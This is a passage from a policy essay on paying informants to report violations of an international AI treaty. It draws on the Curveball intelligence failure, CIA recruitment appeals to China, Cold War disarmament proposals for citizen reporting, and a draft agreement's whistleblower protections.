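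A reward therefore makes each tip more reliable only if it increases honest reports by a larger factor than false ones. Suppose a generous reward doubled the rate of honest tips from 30 to 60 percent but raised the rate of false ones from 2 to 10 percent. The buyer would hear about 30 real projects instead of 15, but only 24 percent of the tips would be right. The reward might still be worthwhile if inspectors could visit all 125 reported sites. But if half of the sites were in the United States and half in China, the visits would take more than three years under the 2025 draft's limit of 20 a year per country.

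A second tip would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. With a false-tip rate of 10 percent, two independent tips about the same project would raise the chance that it was real to 32 percent, and with a rate of 2 percent, to 92 percent. American analysts thought three other people supported Curveball's story, but one was the INC fabricator, another later took back his claim, and the third had provided a single report. A second tip adds very little if both informants belong to the same exile group or have read the same article.

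A failed search should also count as evidence. Suppose inspectors visit all 34 sites in the better case, and each visit to a real project has an 80 percent chance of exposing it. They would find 12 of the 15 real projects and nothing at the other 22 sites, 3 of which were hiding something. A fruitless visit should therefore lower the estimated probability that a site hides a project from 44 to 14 percent. In its memorandum about the mobile plants, the CIA treated fruitless searches as support for the original belief.

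### When the payer is also the accuser

If an inspectorate received the same mixture of tips as a rival government, its tips would be wrong just as often. But a government that buys information about a rival usually means to use it against that rival, which affects how its officials treat a tip.

Officials who buy tips about a rival may start out more suspicious than a neutral person. If they believe that half of all suspected projects are real, a single tip from the worse mixture will leave them 75 percent sure, when it should leave a neutral person 14 percent sure. Their suspicion may be justified, since they may know things the neutral person does not. But if it comes from rivalry, paying for more tips will mostly strengthen a belief they already hold.

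The accusing government also controls what everybody else gets to see. The 2002 estimate attributed its claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, although Curveball had provided about 100 reports and two others had provided one each. Powell and his staff spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, yet the CIA's doubts about Curveball never reached him. The diplomats listening to him had even less chance of learning about them. A country accused in this way of hiding a data centre could plausibly say that the accuser had made it up, and other governments would struggle to tell whether the denial was true.

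Accusers also find it difficult to admit a mistake. By the end of October 2003 the analysts investigating Curveball in Iraq had concluded that his reporting was "all false", but CIA managers did not withdraw it until May 2004. Some analysts attributed part of the delay to worries about how withdrawing it would look to the agency's leaders and the politicians they served.

A government can check a tip against its own satellite images and intercepted messages, which gives it an advantage over an inspectorate. But two years before the Iraq war, the United States had images that contradicted Curveball, and analysts explained them away. American agencies also kept their opinions in most cases after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

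UN inspectors had made more progress in 1995, partly because they had records of their own. Early that year they confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. In August, Hussein Kamel defected. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had overseen the destruction of Iraq's biological agents in 1991. Under pressure from both events, Iraq admitted making large quantities of biological agent before the 1991 Gulf War and handed over a large collection of documents. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's main remaining biological-weapons facility.

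Kamel's defection led to evidence that did not depend on anyone trusting him. Iraq had to produce documents, which the inspectors could compare with import records. The inspectors also had the authority to act on what they learned, whereas a foreign government that had paid a defector for his story would have had no right to demand anything from Iraq.

Iraq apparently blamed Kamel for hiding the documents and expected credit for releasing them, according to a later CIA review that Kerr describes. Instead, the disclosure confirmed that Iraq had misled the inspectors, who became more intrusive. Iraq eventually stopped cooperating, and the inspectors left in December 1998. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of what American agencies knew about Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War had come through those inspections. Curveball's reports began to arrive just over a year after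 the inspectors left, when the Americans had few ways to test them.

### Which claims about AI could anyone check?

The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out in 2006 that investigators can search a country for weapons and weapons factories, but cannot search in the same way for a government's links to terrorists. Similarly, a search can check some claims about AI projects better than others.

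| An insider's claim | What could confirm it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared building holds a large cluster | A visit, satellite images, records of electricity supply | The operator may move the chips before anyone arrives |
| A company diverted chips to a secret project | Serial numbers, sales records, the chip register | Older chips may never have been on the register |
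| A declared cluster carried out a banned training run | Power measurements, training code, monitoring data | The operator may have altered or deleted records |
| A team found a much more efficient training method | Its code and a test run | The informant may have adapted a published idea |
| A government plans to break the treaty | Internal documents, other officials' accounts | Plans change, and there may be nothing to inspect |

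Claims about chips, power use and buildings are the easiest to test, and testing should usually expose false ones. Large projects also leave traces in many places. The CIA review argued that absence of evidence eventually becomes "evidence of absence", because concealment on the scale suspected in Iraq should have left at least incidental references in captured documents. The same reasoning would apply to a very large cluster, but much less to a few dozen chips in an ordinary office.

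Even a physical claim is harder to refute when the object can be moved. Curveball's story survived partly because an empty site could always mean that the trailers had moved on. Chips are easier to move than the buildings and power connections that serve them. For example, 1,000 H100s fit in about 125 eight-chip servers, which a few lorries could carry. An informant should therefore get more credit for identifying the power supply and the suppliers than for saying that the chips were there last month.

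Claims about algorithms are harder to check. An engineer who says that a rival laboratory can train a model with a third of the usual computing could be right, mistaken or lying. Testing the claim would require obtaining and running the method, which might spread knowledge that the treaty was meant to contain. Technical detail does little to show that a source is reliable, since analysts trusted Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and plausible. With published papers and a capable language model, someone who has never worked on a frontier project could probably produce a convincing account of one.

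An inspectorate could reward only reports of physical violations and still serve its purpose. A rival government would find this harder, because what it most wants to know about another country's AI programme probably includes the programme's best methods and what the country's leaders intend to do with them. An informant who lies about these subjects is least likely to be caught, and officials judging such reports are most likely to rely on what they already believe.

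### Paying only for confirmed information

Supporters of rewards can reply that the buyer should pay only after confirming the claim. Rewards that come out of a penalty, like those in the American chip-smuggling bill, already work this way. Suppose the reward is $2 million and a false story has a 5 percent chance of passing the checks. A liar paid in advance would make $2 million, but one paid only after confirmation would make $100,000 on average. People would have much less reason to invent stories for money, and informants would have a reason to supply details that can be checked.

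If this reduced false tips from 10 to 2 percent, the share of tips that were right would rise from 14 to 44 percent. But honest insiders would also bear some of the risk. If the project moved before the inspectors came, or the engineer's government blocked the visit, she would have endangered herself for nothing. If that risk cut honest tips from 30 to 10 percent, only 21 percent of tips would be right, and the buyer would hear about 5 real projects instead of 15.

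How well this rule works also depends on who confirms the information. In May 2003 the CIA described the two captured trailers as probable mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified parts that he said resembled those he had described. If the CIA had paid on confirmation, it might well have paid him that month. An inspectorate could make the same mistake, but it would have less reason to want the claim confirmed if it had not already made the accusation itself.

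Paying only after a claim is confirmed does not deter an exile group that wants a war more than the money. It also works badly for asylum, because an engineer who has exposed a secret project can't safely wait at home while inspectors check her story. Expelling people whose claims failed would frighten honest informants as well as liars. A payer could instead grant asylum according to the danger a person faces and withhold only the cash until the claim is confirmed. Some liars would still gain asylum, but officials would not need to defend a false story to justify having taken someone in.

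## Would a rival treat a national bounty as spy recruitment and race harder?

A bounty that bought only accurate tips could still do harm if the offer itself frightened the rival. The fear is that it would set off a series of reactions:

1. One government's offer reaches the people who build AI in a rival country.
2. The rival's security services cannot tell whether the buyer wants evidence of a treaty violation or the design of a model, so they assume it wants the design.
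3. They tighten secrecy. Fewer people learn about each project, and those who do have less freedom to travel or talk to inspectors.
4. The government that made the offer can now see less, so it becomes less confident that the rival is keeping the treaty.
5. Each side builds faster, perhaps in secret, in case the other is already doing so.

Two governments can end up racing harder even if neither wants to. International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive step looks threatening to another and the other responds in kind. If a country builds air-raid shelters because it fears an attack, its neighbour may wonder whether it is preparing to start a war and survive the retaliation. The neighbour then arms itself, which seems to confirm the first country's fear.

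The dilemma is worst when defensive steps look like offensive ones and reacting late is dangerous, and both may be true of AI. A request for evidence about a secret training run looks much like a request for the run's secrets. Leads in AI can also be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government with so short a lead might not wait for proof that its rival was cheating.

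Real cases show that governments treat offers of money to insiders as espionage. The evidence is much weaker that one more offer would change how secretive they are or how fast they build.

### Would the offer reach anyone?

The nearest precedent for an open offer to Chinese insiders is a series of Mandarin videos the CIA has published on social media. Two, released on 1 May 2025, appealed to Chinese officials to become informants. In January 2026 the agency published instructions for contacting it without leaving traces, and asked for information about government, military or economic matters. According to Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China*, the agency did not say what informants would receive in return.

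The following month the CIA released a film about a fictional army officer who decides to contact the agency for his family's sake. The accompanying Chinese text also asked for information on science and advanced technology, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports in *CIA încearcă să recruteze spioni dintre militarii lui Xi Jinping, pe YouTube*. That could include AI, but none of these appeals specifically targeted AI developers, and none is known to have offered a specific sum. They are therefore better evidence of how the Chinese government reacts to open recruitment than of what a bounty would achieve.

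*CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports a CIA official's claim that the videos had produced new sources in China and that "their wall isn't perfect". Nobody outside the agency can check this, and the agency would have reason to say it even if it were false, because it might encourage other informants and worry Chinese officials. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) reports that the videos touched on common anxieties about one-party rule, but that many Chinese people found them unappealing.

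Both accounts could be true. An appeal that repels nearly everyone can still work if it persuades one insider in a thousand. AI researchers who follow foreign work are probably easier to reach than most officials. It seems safe to assume that some would hear about a large reward, and that their government would know they had.

### Would the rival see anything but espionage?

Within days of the May 2025 videos, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them a "naked political provocation" and accused the United States of luring Chinese personnel to surrender, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing slams CIA recruitment ads as ‘naked political provocation’* (2025). In June the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency, said it would inevitably expose anyone the CIA recruited by such public means. TRT World's *China slams CIA for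 violating spycraft with public recruitment efforts* reports that the ministry also called the campaign a severe violation of the norms of international relations.

These replies show little about how China would treat a reward for reporting treaty violations, because the CIA was asking for spies and the ministry was right to call that spy recruitment. A later statement shows how widely the ministry defines espionage. In June 2026 it warned that foreign agencies were paying people to take photographs or collect measurements at military and technology exhibitions. It argued that scraps of public information could reveal core secrets once collected and analysed, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). A ministry that is suspicious of paid photographs of public exhibits would certainly be suspicious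 of a paid report on a secret data centre's power supply.

American officials reason similarly when China is the buyer. Reuters' *Chinese spies using online job platforms to recruit* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, issued a bulletin in June 2026 about Chinese spies who use job websites to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The recruiters pose as consultancies or think tanks and pay for written reports. They pay much more for sensitive ones and combine many reports into "a comprehensive operational picture", as TechRadar explains in *FBI warns that China is luring Western military and intelligence operatives*. The opening statement at a congressional hearing that month listed "talent recruitment programs" alongside cyber intrusions and blackmail as parts of a Chinese campaign against the United States,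 according to a U.S. House of Representatives transcript (2026).

Suppose China's government advertised $2 million for proof that an American company had trained a model above the treaty's limit. OpenAI already warns its employees that outsiders seeking its secrets may offer them money, and staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. These companies and the FBI seem unlikely to tell staff that the Chinese offer is different because it concerns only violations.

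A US promise to buy only evidence of violations would be especially hard to believe after September 2026, when Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said publicly that economic competition made Chinese companies a legitimate target for espionage in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, which relays a New York Times report, describes his remarks as a subtle departure from the practice of earlier administrations, which had tried to separate spying for national defence and foreign policy from spying for commercial gain. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct economic espionage, though Washington later accused China of breaking the agreement.

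The Chinese state newspaper Global Times interpreted the CIA's remarks on economic espionage as treating anything in which China becomes competitive as a security threat (*CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China*, 2026). CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports that they raised tensions before a planned meeting of the American and Chinese leaders. Chinese officials who heard the remarks would probably assume that anything an informant gave an American office would also reach the CIA.

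A government would have reason to worry about a rival's bounty even if the rival wanted only proof of a violation. To prove that a training run exceeded the limit, an engineer might hand over logs that show how much computing it used. The same logs might also show the size of the model and the settings that made the run work.

### What followed the appeals, and what was happening anyway?

The escalation argument also holds only if the offer makes the rival more secretive. China has clearly become more restrictive with its AI staff since the CIA released the May 2025 videos, but the order of events suggests that the videos were at most a minor cause.

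Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States by early March 2025, two months before the CIA's May videos, though there was no formal ban. GZERO Media (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials feared the travellers might reveal information about China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

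In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was restricting travel by AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders and researchers. The CIA had already made several appeals, so the timing is consistent with a reaction to them. But China already limited travel by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and top executives of state-owned companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. The new restrictions extended that system to an industry China had come to regard as strategic.

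Press accounts also give a different motive for the restrictions. Park (2026), in *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself*, connects them to brain drain, as technology companies worldwide compete for the people who train AI models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, new outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders. Such a rule seems better suited to stopping a company from moving its engineers abroad than to catching an informant.

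None of these accounts links the controls to the CIA's videos. The two could still be connected, since a government may not explain its security measures, and fear of leaks was among the reasons reported in 2025. But the only responses that clearly followed the appeals were condemnations and promises to act. After the February 2026 video, Lin said that China would take "all necessary measures" against infiltration and sabotage, according to CBS News. China's most damaging known action against American spying came much earlier, in a two-year counterintelligence campaign that began in 2010 and cost the United States a string of sources in the country, as Cohen recalls.

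The United States has been tightening AI security too, although no foreign government is known to have advertised a bounty for information about US AI companies. According to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by vetting staff.

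A week later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. These were export controls on two models rather than a measure aimed at foreign staff, and there is no sign that foreign recruitment prompted them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials had separately considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

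That proposal suggests how an American government might respond to a Chinese bounty. American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Trump administration officials have already called the employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, according to Mint. A well-advertised Chinese reward would strengthen their case, and the people harmed would mainly be employees who had never considered taking it.

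American companies may also have more room to tighten security. Witnesses told a House committee in July 2026 that protection against foreign spies had not kept pace with the threat, and the government had no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A new bounty might change less in China than in the United States, because the Chinese government has already imposed restrictions that a bounty could otherwise provoke.

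### How much would a crackdown cancel?

Suppose an offer did make the rival more secretive. In the earlier example, 200 people knew about a secret project, and a reward doubled each person's yearly chance of reporting it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. That raised the chance of at least one report in a year from 18 to 33 percent. If the rival responds by halving the number of people who know, the chance returns to 18 percent. The buyer has then paid for the programme and angered the rival without becoming more likely to hear about the project.

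The table adds two worse responses. Its last column includes the other checks, such as satellites and inspections, which independently have a 30 percent chance of exposing the project. In the last row, the rival also obstructs inspectors, which cuts that chance to 20 percent.

| Situation | People who know | Each person's chance of reporting | At least one report in a year | Exposure by any means |
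|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 43% |
| Bounty, and the rival does not react | 200 | 0.2% | 33% | 53% |
| Bounty, and the rival halves the number who know | 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 43% |
| Bounty, and the rival also frightens the rest into silence | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 37% |
| Bounty, and the rival halves the number and obstructs inspectors | 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 35% |

Halving the number of people who know therefore only cancels the bounty's benefit. The buyer ends up worse off if the crackdown also frightens people who would have spoken without a reward, or if the rival stops cooperating with the treaty's other checks. The loss of cooperation seems the greater danger, because a treaty would rely on inspections and monitoring for most of its verification, and a government that already resented them could use the bounty as an excuse to obstruct them.

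The buyer's confidence follows the same pattern. If the buyer initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the rival was running such a project, a year without a report should lower this to 14 percent if the rival had not reacted to the bounty. If the rival had halved the number of people who knew about the project, the chance should fall only to 17 percent, the same as without a bounty. The bounty would leave the buyer less confident than no bounty only if the rival had cut that number by more than half.

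Halving the number of people who know about a project is also difficult. If a rival dismissed 100 of 200 people, those 100 would still know about it, and some might hold a grudge. A rival could keep the number down only for projects that began after the offer, and even then a smaller team might take longer, giving its members more time to talk. If 100 people needed two years to do what 200 would have done in one, the chance of at least one report over the life of the project would still be 33 percent.

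In practice the delay would probably be shorter. A government would first exclude those it needed least, such as administrators and junior staff, and AI systems could take over some of the work. It might also have few people left to exclude, because a state breaking a treaty has reason to tell as few people as possible even if no one offers a reward. In that case the crackdown would mostly affect legitimate laboratories, whose staff might otherwise have noticed missing chips or a colleague who moved to an unnamed project.

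### Would either side build faster?

A government deciding whether to break its own promise would weigh the cost of a secret programme against the loss it would suffer if it did nothing while its rival cheated. Suppose the programme would prevent that loss and costs a quarter as much. It is then worth its cost, on average, once the government thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the rival is cheating.

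Suppose a government that is keeping the treaty initially puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 20 percent. Suppose also that a cheating state would respond to a bounty with a secrecy crackdown 90 percent of the time, and an honest one 60 percent of the time. A crackdown should then raise the government's estimate to 27 percent, which could be past the point at which it would begin to hedge. If it did hedge, the rival would have good reason to suspect it as well.

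But if honest states would crack down 85 percent of the time, the same crackdown should raise the estimate only to 21 percent, and the government would not hedge. The real rate is probably closer to 85 percent, since China and the United States both guard their AI industries without any treaty to violate. Officials may read more into new secrecy than that, though. The American analysts who believed Curveball treated almost everything Iraq did as a sign of concealment.

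Some evidence suggests that American leaders respond to suspected espionage with calls to win the AI race. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI over a recording device hidden in a conference room. His lawyer pointed out that the charge concerned illegal recording and that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, nonetheless said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying the United States needs to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

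Clayton's reaction shows how easily people can turn a suspected leak into an argument for racing, even before anyone has established that a foreign state was involved. But it isn't evidence that the incident made anyone build faster, because his government already wanted to win and the case gave him another reason for a policy he supported. A month before the arrest, Ellis had said that the outcome of the competition with China "will be dictated by who has the superior technology", according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

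The answer therefore depends largely on whether a treaty is in force. If there is none, and both countries are already building about as fast as their chips, electricity and money allow, a bounty can't speed them up much, though it could still damage treaty talks. If a treaty is holding them back, a bounty could undermine that restraint. But a government with a treaty to enforce also has a much better reason to offer a bounty, and its rival would have to break the treaty to race, which would be risky if the other checks worked well.

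### The case for offering one anyway

Governments already spy on each other's AI industries, and each expects the other to do so. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft agreement supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify each other's compliance because the two countries trust each other so little. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may be able to use national intelligence without anyone's cooperation, though it is more adversarial than other methods and harder for third parties to check. If a treaty can survive satellites, intercepted messages and secret informants, a published reward seems unlikely to destroy it.

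An open offer may even be less hostile than ordinary recruitment. An intelligence officer who secretly recruits an engineer may want a long relationship and any information the engineer can get, from the model's design to private details about officials, whereas a bounty could cover a short, published list of violations and end with a single payment. The rival could read the terms, warn its staff, complain to the treaty's council or make the same offer in return. A government that was keeping the treaty would have no violations for insiders to report, so it would lose little as long as the government offering the bounty rejected false tips and bought nothing else.

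The bounty might also prevent violations even if nobody claims it. If a government would lose as much from exposure as it would gain from success, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 50 percent. In the example, the bounty raised that chance from 43 to 53 percent. A government could bring that chance back down by halving its staff, but its secret project would then have fewer people and less contact with outside colleagues. The treaty exists to slow such projects, so a bounty that slowed one would help even if nobody reported it.

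Supporters can also point out that the CIA's videos did not visibly make things much worse. China condemned them, but press accounts of its replies describe no specific retaliation. However, China had little cooperation on AI to withdraw at the time. A treaty with inspectors inside Chinese data centres would give an offended government an easy way to retaliate, which it did not have in 2025. A bounty therefore looks less risky and easier to defend when a rival is already obstructing inspectors than when inspections are going well.

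### Could limits on the offer make it believable?

Narrowing a bounty could make it less threatening. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing in a verification programme to be "narrowly scoped" and non-public, so that it doesn't expose models, data or code. A government could copy this by paying for the location of an undeclared cluster, the number of chips in it or the date of a training run, and refusing everything else, but its rival would have to take its word that it was doing so.

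A signal is believable when a government with bad intentions would lose too much by sending it. Such a government would lose nothing by promising to refuse code from informants, because only it and the informant would know if it broke the promise. Some other limits would be easier to check.

| Limit on the offer | Could the rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Refuse code, model weights and training data | Hardly, since it cannot see what informants hand over |
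| Keep tips away from intelligence agencies and companies | It can read the law, but cannot see who reads the tips |
| Pass every tip to the inspectorate | Partly, because inspectors know what they received but not what the buyer kept |
| Settle informants in a third country | Mostly, if that country confirms where they live |
| Pay the buyer's own citizens on the same terms | Yes, because the rule is public and the first case would test it |

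A rival could test whether the buyer really refuses code by sending an officer posing as an engineer to offer some. The rival would catch the buyer cheating if the buyer accepted, but it would learn little from a refusal, because a competent intelligence service might spot the trap and still accept code from the next person.

Even if the United States refused to accept files, it could still learn what an informant knows. A researcher who moves there after exposing a project can explain its methods in conversation, and may get a job at an American laboratory. For a government already worried about brain drain, relocation could be the most threatening part of the offer. Settling informants in a neutral country and barring them from AI work for a few years would ease this fear, but it would also make the offer less attractive to the researchers who know most.

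Passing tips to the inspectorate would help more if the buyer had to do it before paying. The accused government could then see that each announced payment matched a violation inspectors had investigated. It could not rule out secret payments for other information, but the CIA can already make those without a bounty. The inspectorate would need to remove details that might identify the informant, which could leave some tips too vague to investigate.

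A government could best reassure its rival by making the same offer at home. If the United States promised to pay American engineers for evidence of American violations, and not to prosecute them for giving it, it would be taking a risk that a government interested only in stealing secrets would avoid. The rival could watch how the first engineer to come forward was treated. Secrecy laws in both countries might prevent such an offer, and security officials would probably oppose it because foreign spies could use the same channel to get American secrets out.

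## How would an international inspectorate run its own rewards?

The parties would have agreed to the reward offer in the treaty, so an inspectorate would not have to persuade anyone that it applied equally to every country. The inspectorate would still need rules on who qualifies, how to check informants' claims, when to pay them and where they could go afterwards. The earliest proposals for such rules date from 1958 to 1961, when scientists and lawyers were planning treaties to abolish most weapons. The planners all wanted citizens to report their own governments to an international body, but they disagreed about paying informants.

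### The plans of 1958 to 1961

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, asked how inspectors could catch a country secretly building missiles. After studying hidden arms production in Weimar Germany and British-ruled Palestine, he concluded that a determined group could defeat inspectors who watched only factories, materials and products. But building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough by his estimate to devastate any large country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. With so many people involved, a single defection could expose the project.

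Melman called his solution "inspection by the people". The treaty would oblige citizens to report violations, and the inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain what to look for. Informants would send their reports by post. To check that the post was secure, inspectors would constantly mail themselves letters from all over the country and treat any missing or opened letter as a warning. Melman wanted the inspectorate to protect informants automatically, perhaps by helping them move abroad, but his plan did not include paying them.

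Melman's colleague William Evan organised opinion polls in six countries. The share of people who said they would report someone secretly making forbidden weapons ranged from 50 percent in Britain to 83 percent in Japan. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) reports that 84 percent of scientists and engineers were willing, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. However, the question didn't say that the respondent's own government was making the weapons, and respondents took no risk by saying yes. Melman did not assume that people would act as they answered. He had no comparable data for the Soviet Union, where he thought inspectors might have to work almost without the public's help.

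Lewis Bohn, who had the same idea independently, favoured financial and other rewards. Rotblat recounts that Bohn also wanted every party to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectorate. According to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout each country that could take anonymous calls even if the government tapped the lines.

*World Peace Through World Law*, by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a revised UN Charter that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. In the clauses that Rotblat quotes, the General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum, and no country could penalise them. These clauses don't specify the amount of the reward.

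In *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conferences of scientists on arms control, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961) proposed paying people to report treaty violations. He argued that no treaty could foresee every way of cheating. Since any great power could withdraw once it lost confidence in the others, each would have to find its own way to convince them that it was complying. An American president could explain on television why the country wanted to keep the treaty, admit that over-zealous officials might break it, and declare it a patriotic duty to report them to an international commission. Anyone who exposed a major violation would receive $1 million (more than $10 million today) tax-free and could take it abroad.

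A government that blamed over-zealous officials could accept a report without admitting that it had lied. This could suit an AI treaty, because a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Szilard doubted that the same speech would work in the Soviet Union, where people might not believe that any agency would defy its orders.

*The Voice of the Dolphins* (Szilard, 1961) presents the rest of the scheme as satirical fiction, in which dolphins convene a disarmament conference. Russian scientists at the conference propose that the commission open offices in every Russian city, where an informant could walk in with his family and make a statement. If the commission thought the statement revealed a violation, the Russian government would deposit $1 million at once and get it back only by proving the information wrong. Informants who chose to stay in Russia would report to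 the commission every six months, to show that nobody had arrested or shot them, and would collect an instalment each time. Arresting an informant would itself violate the treaty, and whoever reported the arrest would earn another $1 million.

Szilard discussed citizen reporting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1960. After further conversations in Moscow, he believed the Soviet government would seriously consider the idea, but he wasn't certain that the government could create conditions in which its citizens would report violations.

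His scheme assumed that countries would have almost no military secrets left after disarmament, so informants could say whatever they liked. In the story, the Russians warn that the plan would fail while they still had mobile rockets to hide, and the conference considers letting governments watch informants as they give their information, which would end any anonymity. The assumption would not hold under an AI treaty, because AI laboratories would still have valuable secrets. An inspectorate would have to limit what informants could hand over, and do so without letting their governments listen.

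### Could a game show whether people would report?

Szilard saw that if nobody was cheating, people who searched and found nothing would soon stop looking. He therefore suggested that the American government hide some bombs and rockets and invite the public to find them. Committees of three to seven people would hide the weapons, and each member would receive a yearly bonus equal to his salary while the committee's weapon stayed hidden. Each committee would write an account of what it had done. The government would seal the accounts in numbered envelopes, add some envelopes containing only blank paper, and deposit them all with the commission.

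Whenever a citizen found a weapon, the government would have to name the matching envelope. If it couldn't, the weapon was not part of the game, and the government had broken the treaty.

Other countries could estimate how well the public was searching by opening some of the remaining envelopes. Suppose the government deposited 200 envelopes, and citizens found 60 decoys in a year. If foreign officials opened 50 of the other 140 envelopes and found accounts of decoys in 14 of them, about 39 decoys would probably still be hidden. The public would then have found about 60 percent of the roughly 99 decoys.

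Parties to an AI treaty could do the same with small clusters of chips in unlisted buildings. The inspectorate could then measure how often people report such sites, which nobody knows now. A decoy with 100 H100s would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, and its owner could return the chips to ordinary use afterwards. The game might also protect honest insiders. An engineer who reported a real secret site could say she had taken it for a decoy, and her government would find it awkward to prosecute her for joining a game it had organised.

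Szilard argued that people would be just as likely to find a real hidden weapon as a decoy. That seems too optimistic, because a government would choose the staff of a real project more carefully and threaten them with punishments worse than losing a bonus. The share of decoys found would therefore probably be an upper limit on the share of real weapons found.

### Doubts about paying informants

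Ten years later, writing for a Cornell seminar, Portnoy set out four conditions for popular reporting. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a safe way to do it, they must be able to recognise a violation, and the inspectorate must be able to tell whether a report is true.

He thought willingness would be the hardest to secure. He found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. He expected little from laws that made silence a crime, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing. He thought the best hope was to convince people that the treaty served their country and themselves.

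Portnoy also thought states would probably reject telephone offices and walk-in offices as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty, and preferred Melman's test letters. An inspectorate could now send itself test messages from computers inside each country to check whether the government was blocking its channel. The tests would not show whether anyone was reading the messages, since a security service can copy an email without leaving the marks it might leave on an envelope.

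Portnoy's model for screening out false reports was the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received about 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 percent without asking the accused government to comment and about 150 more after hearing from the government, which left 53, or just over 1 percent. If an inspectorate were as strict with 1,000 tips about one country, about 12 would remain, which is within the 2025 draft's limit of 20 visits a year. The comparison is loose, because a legal complaint can fail for reasons unrelated to its truth. Portnoy would have let a rival power do the first round of checking with its own intelligence, which the accused state would probably resent.

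Rotblat, a physicist and a founder of the Pugwash conferences, revived the idea after the Cold War for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He wanted national law to make reporting both a right and a duty. He doubted that informants should be paid more than their expenses, since he thought reporting should come from moral obligation and feared that money would encourage false reports. He would have ignored anonymous reports, checked each informant's good faith before acting and possibly punished deliberate lies.

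These safeguards would make an inspectorate's work easier, but ignoring anonymous reports could exclude the people inspectors would most need to hear from under an AI treaty. An engineer in a country that jails informants may be willing to report only anonymously. If she identifies the building and its electricity supply, inspectors can check her claim without knowing who she is.

### What Article X would promise an informant

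The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues contains the most complete protections written for AI insiders. Article X defines a "Covered Whistleblower" as someone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers all qualify. The definition would cover the engineer, as well as an electrician or customs officer who helped to expose her building.

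Informants would qualify for protection whether they reported to the inspectorate or to any government that had signed the agreement. An engineer who answered a rival government's bounty could claim that protection, and her own government would be bound not to punish her. Her government would probably struggle to accept this, and negotiators who wanted insiders to use the inspectorate could limit protection to those who did.

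The main clauses would work as follows:

- *Retaliation.* Governments must prohibit and prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment, travel bans and other punishment. The protection extends to family members and close associates who helped the informant or are in danger because of her.
- *Non-disclosure agreements.* A contract cannot stop anyone from making a protected report.
- *Channels.* The inspectorate must run secure and confidential channels that people can use anonymously if they wish, and governments must set up domestic ones that connect to them. Revealing an informant's identity without authorisation is itself a violation.
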